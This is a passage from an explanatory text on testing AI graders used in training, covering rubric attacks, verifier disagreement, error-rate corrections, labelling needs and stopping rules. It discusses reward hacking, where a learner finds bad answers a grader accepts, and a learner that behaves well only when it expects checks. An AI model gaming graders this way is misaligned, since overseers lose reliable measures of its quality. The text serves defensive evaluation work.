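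Attacks succeeded against 8% to 26% of rubrics on the main set of 150 questions, depending on which of 11 models wrote the rubrics. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, attacks succeeded against 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed the certificates withstood all 45 attacks, so good rubrics were possible for these questions. Asking three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the attacks' success rates on the hard set, but only to between 22% and 49%.

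Qin and colleagues then changed only the verifier. They kept 45 rubrics, attacking answers, certificates and judge's scores exactly the same.

| Verifier | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 45 (33.3%) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 45 (66.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 45 (75.6%) |

The rubrics were equally good in all three rows, so the difference came entirely from the verifiers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini also flagged all 15 answers that Claude had flagged, which suggests that those 15 were real violations. But all the verifiers read the same certificates, and an audit found that some of the supposedly honest answers used for comparison left out things their certificates required, so the verifiers' agreement doesn't settle which figure is right. A developer who uses an AI verifier in a trial should report results from several verifiers and have people examine the answers they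 disagree on.

Passing a test shows only that one attacker, or one amount of selection, failed to break the grader, but a long training run applies far more optimization pressure.

### Predicting the gain from human ratings

A developer may want to estimate how far people would benefit before generating any new answers. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a way to do this from existing answers that at least two people have rated. With $K$ for the KL divergence, they predict the gain in average human rating as

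$$\text{gain} \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK, \qquad A=\sqrt{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(J,r)}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $J$ is the human rating, $r$ is the grader's score and $\sigma_r$ is the spread of those scores. $A$ is large when human ratings rise steeply with the grader's scores. $B$ is a correction that is negative when the gain starts to level off as selection gets stronger. If $A$ is 0.5 and $B$ is −0.6, the predicted gain at $K=0.10$ is 0.098 points, compared with 0.158 without the correction. Gao and colleagues' curve for best-of-$n$ sampling has the same shape, but they fitted it after optimising, whereas Choi and colleagues estimate theirs beforehand.

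The researchers estimated $A$ and $B$ from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gain on the rest. For human ratings of summaries, the predictions at $K=0.10$ were off by an average of 0.017 points, and the actual gain averaged 0.215 points. With GPT-4o as the grader, the average error was 0.012 points and the average gain was 0.068. In these tests, the researchers gave more weight to high-scoring items in a fixed collection and did not train a model.

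The forecast covers only very gentle optimisation. Choi and colleagues checked it mainly up to a divergence of $K=0.10$, and just picking the better of two answers produces a divergence of about 0.19. When they trained a small model, it gained about half as much as the idealised calculation gave at the same divergence, and that test used a second reward model in place of people. A good forecast therefore supports only a small first step of optimisation, though a poor one is still a reason not to start. If a plan falls outside the checked range, Choi and colleagues advise developers to optimise less, measure the gain directly or stop using the grader.

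### Repeating the tests on the learner's newest outputs

The learner's outputs change during training, and the grader's error rates can change with them, so a developer has to repeat the tests on the newest outputs.

Suppose that a grader accepted 90% of good answers and 5% of bad ones before training. After training, it passes 80% of the learner's outputs. To find out how many are good, let $q$ be the share of good outputs, $a$ the share of good outputs that the grader accepts, and $f$ its false-pass rate. The outputs that pass are the good ones it accepts and the bad ones it accepts, so the share that passes is

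$$p = qa + (1-q)f = f + q(a-f)$$

Subtracting $f$ from both sides and dividing by $a-f$ gives

$$q=\frac{p-f}{a-f}$$

If the old error rates still hold, $q$ is $0.75/0.85$, so 88% of the outputs are good. But if the false-pass rate on the new outputs has risen to 70%, $q$ is $0.10/0.20$, so only 50% are good, and the share of bad outputs among those that pass has risen from under 1% to 44%. The pass rate is 80% in both cases, so nobody could detect the difference from the grader's scores alone.

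This correction is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to measure how common a condition is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using it, with a confidence interval, for results from LLM judges. It works well if the error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption and applies the correction to an AI judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers. The assumption is much riskier in reinforcement learning, which rewards a learner for finding bad answers that the grader accepts.

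The correction also becomes unstable when $a-f$ is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). Suppose the developer labels 100 bad outputs and the grader accepts 70 of them. The true false-pass rate could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. Even if the other figures are exact, the corrected share of good outputs falls from 66% to 9% across that range. With very few labels, the formula can give impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates were below zero because one error rate was estimated from three labelled items.

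In the example with 50% good outputs, people would have to label about 200 random outputs to find those 100 bad ones. The same 200 labels can be used to estimate the share of good outputs to within about seven percentage points, without any correction. A developer who already has fresh labels may be better off using them this way.

### How many labels a low false-pass rate needs

People can also label outputs to check that the false-pass rate is still low. Suppose it is exactly 1%. The grader then rejects each bad answer with probability 0.99, and rejects all of $n$ independently sampled bad answers with probability $0.99^n$. For this to be at most 5%,

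$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

A developer therefore needs 299 bad answers, and the grader must reject every one. If the grader's false-pass rate were 1% or higher, it would have less than a 5% chance of rejecting them all, so this result puts the rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the grader accepts one bad answer, the developer needs about 470 to reach the same conclusion. Putting the rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 bad answers with none accepted.

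If 88% of the outputs are good, people have to label about 2,550 to find 300 bad ones. They also have to sample from all the outputs, because answers the grader has already rejected can't include a false pass. Ten rewordings of each of 30 bad answers would not count as 300 independent answers.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the labelling needed for a different measurement, the correlation between a judge's scores and human scores. It selects a small set of answers on which the judge agrees with other AI models about as much as it does on the full collection, and people label only that set. This cut the number of labels needed by 32.5%. Because the set is deliberately not random, it can't support the calculation above.

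A clean result on 300 bad answers doesn't rule out a very rare trick, which further training could make common. The result applies only to the version of the learner that produced the answers, so the developer has to repeat the check as training continues.

### How much a second grader can save

Human labels are expensive, so a developer might combine a few of them with thousands of verdicts from an AI grader. The usual method averages the AI verdicts, then corrects that average by the average difference between human and AI verdicts on the labelled outputs. If the grader passes 80% of all outputs, and its pass rate on the labelled ones is 30 percentage points higher than the human pass rate, the corrected estimate is 50%.

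Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, under any such method, a judge no more accurate than the model it assesses can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. The best method needs a fraction $1-\rho^2$ of the human labels otherwise needed, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts, each coded as 1 or 0, so halving the labels requires $\rho^2$ to be one half.

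A short argument shows why $\rho^2$ can't be larger. Divide the outputs into four shares: good and accepted ($w$), good and rejected ($x$), bad and accepted ($y$), and bad and rejected ($z$). The model is right in a share $w+x$ of cases, and the judge in a share $w+z$. If the judge is right no more often than the model, $z$ is at most $x$, which means that at least half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation is

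$$\rho^2=\frac{(wz-xy)^2}{(w+x)(y+z)(w+y)(x+z)}\le\frac{w^2z^2}{w\cdot z\cdot w\cdot 2z}=\frac12$$

provided the judge's verdicts are at least positively related to the truth. The inequality holds because dropping $xy$ can only increase the numerator, while the four factors below it are at least $w$, $z$, $w$ and $2z$.

The savings are often smaller than this. In the earlier example, the grader could save 47% of the labels when its false-pass rate was 5%, but only 6% if that rate rose to 70%. A grader therefore replaces the fewest human labels when it is failing, which is when the developer most needs accurate results. Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings of more than half in their experiments, and only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

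A high agreement rate leaves room for large errors in comparisons. A judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can underrate one model by five points and overrate another by five. If the two models are the learner before and after training, its scores could show a ten-point gain when the learner hasn't improved.

The theorem is about how much effort it takes to measure average quality. A weak grader may still be useful in training, but the developer can't rely on it to replace the people who check it.

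### Who checks the reference labels

All these tests assume that someone knows the right verdict. In law, experts often disagree about it. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how people and AI systems grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, on a scale where 1 means no random error, and the average of all 17 reached 0.96. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ graders, each with reliability $R$, as

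$$\frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

For three professors this comes to 0.81. As with several AI graders, averaging leaves any mistake that all of them share.

According to Nagl, important exams have two people mark each answer independently and a third resolve large differences. Organisers also include answers with known marks to catch examiners who have become stricter or more lenient. A developer could do the same for a grader's reference labels. Labellers should not see the grader's verdict first, since Nagl cites evidence that seeing an earlier mark influences examiners.

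Some disagreements have no single right answer. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and well argued, even if they disagree with its result. Nagl found no study that had tested an AI grader on such alternative solutions. For a grader in training, the people who wrote the standard should decide whether both answers are acceptable and record the decision. If they can't decide, the developer should report the case as disputed and count neither verdict as an error.

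Reference labels need testing too. An early certificate in ImpossibleRubrics accepted a confident answer that vitamin D does not reduce mortality, when the evidence was too weak to say either way. The verifier would therefore have passed a bad answer even though it applied its instructions correctly. The researchers found the mistake in a calibration check and revised the certificate to reject overconfident answers in both directions.

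### When a failed test should stop training

If a grader fails a test before training, the developer has reason to repair it or use it for fewer tasks. For example, if it misjudges answers on one held-out subject, the developer can leave that subject out of the reward and train on human examples instead. A failure on the newest outputs from the model being trained is more urgent, because each further training step may reinforce the answers that the grader wrongly scored highly.

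When the grader gives one point for a pass and none for a fail, $a-f$ in the correction formula is also how much more reward a good answer gets than a bad one, on average. In the example, it falls from 0.85 to 0.20. At zero, good answers get no more reward than bad ones on average, and below zero they get less. A developer should stop training well before $a-f$ reaches zero, because the grader may always pass one type of bad answer even while the average is positive. Training should also stop if people rate the newest outputs lower than earlier ones while the grader's scores rise. For outputs that could cause serious harm, one confirmed false pass may be enough reason to stop.

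Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of failing a sound grader, and the checks are independent, 20 checks will produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. A sensible response to a failed check is to pause, label a fresh random sample and resume only if the grader passes. A test with too few labels to decide does not count as a pass. If the second sample confirms the failure, the developer should return to the last version of the learner that passed, and the repaired grader must repeat the whole sequence.

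Signals that are easier to collect than labels can help the developer decide when to use the labels. A sudden increase in answer length or a change in the self-internalization gap could prompt an early check, though neither shows whether the grader is right. None of these tests shows why the learner behaves well. A reward-seeking learner could always give good answers because it expects someone to check them, so the developer needs a separate test, such as giving copies of the learner conflicting beliefs about the grader.
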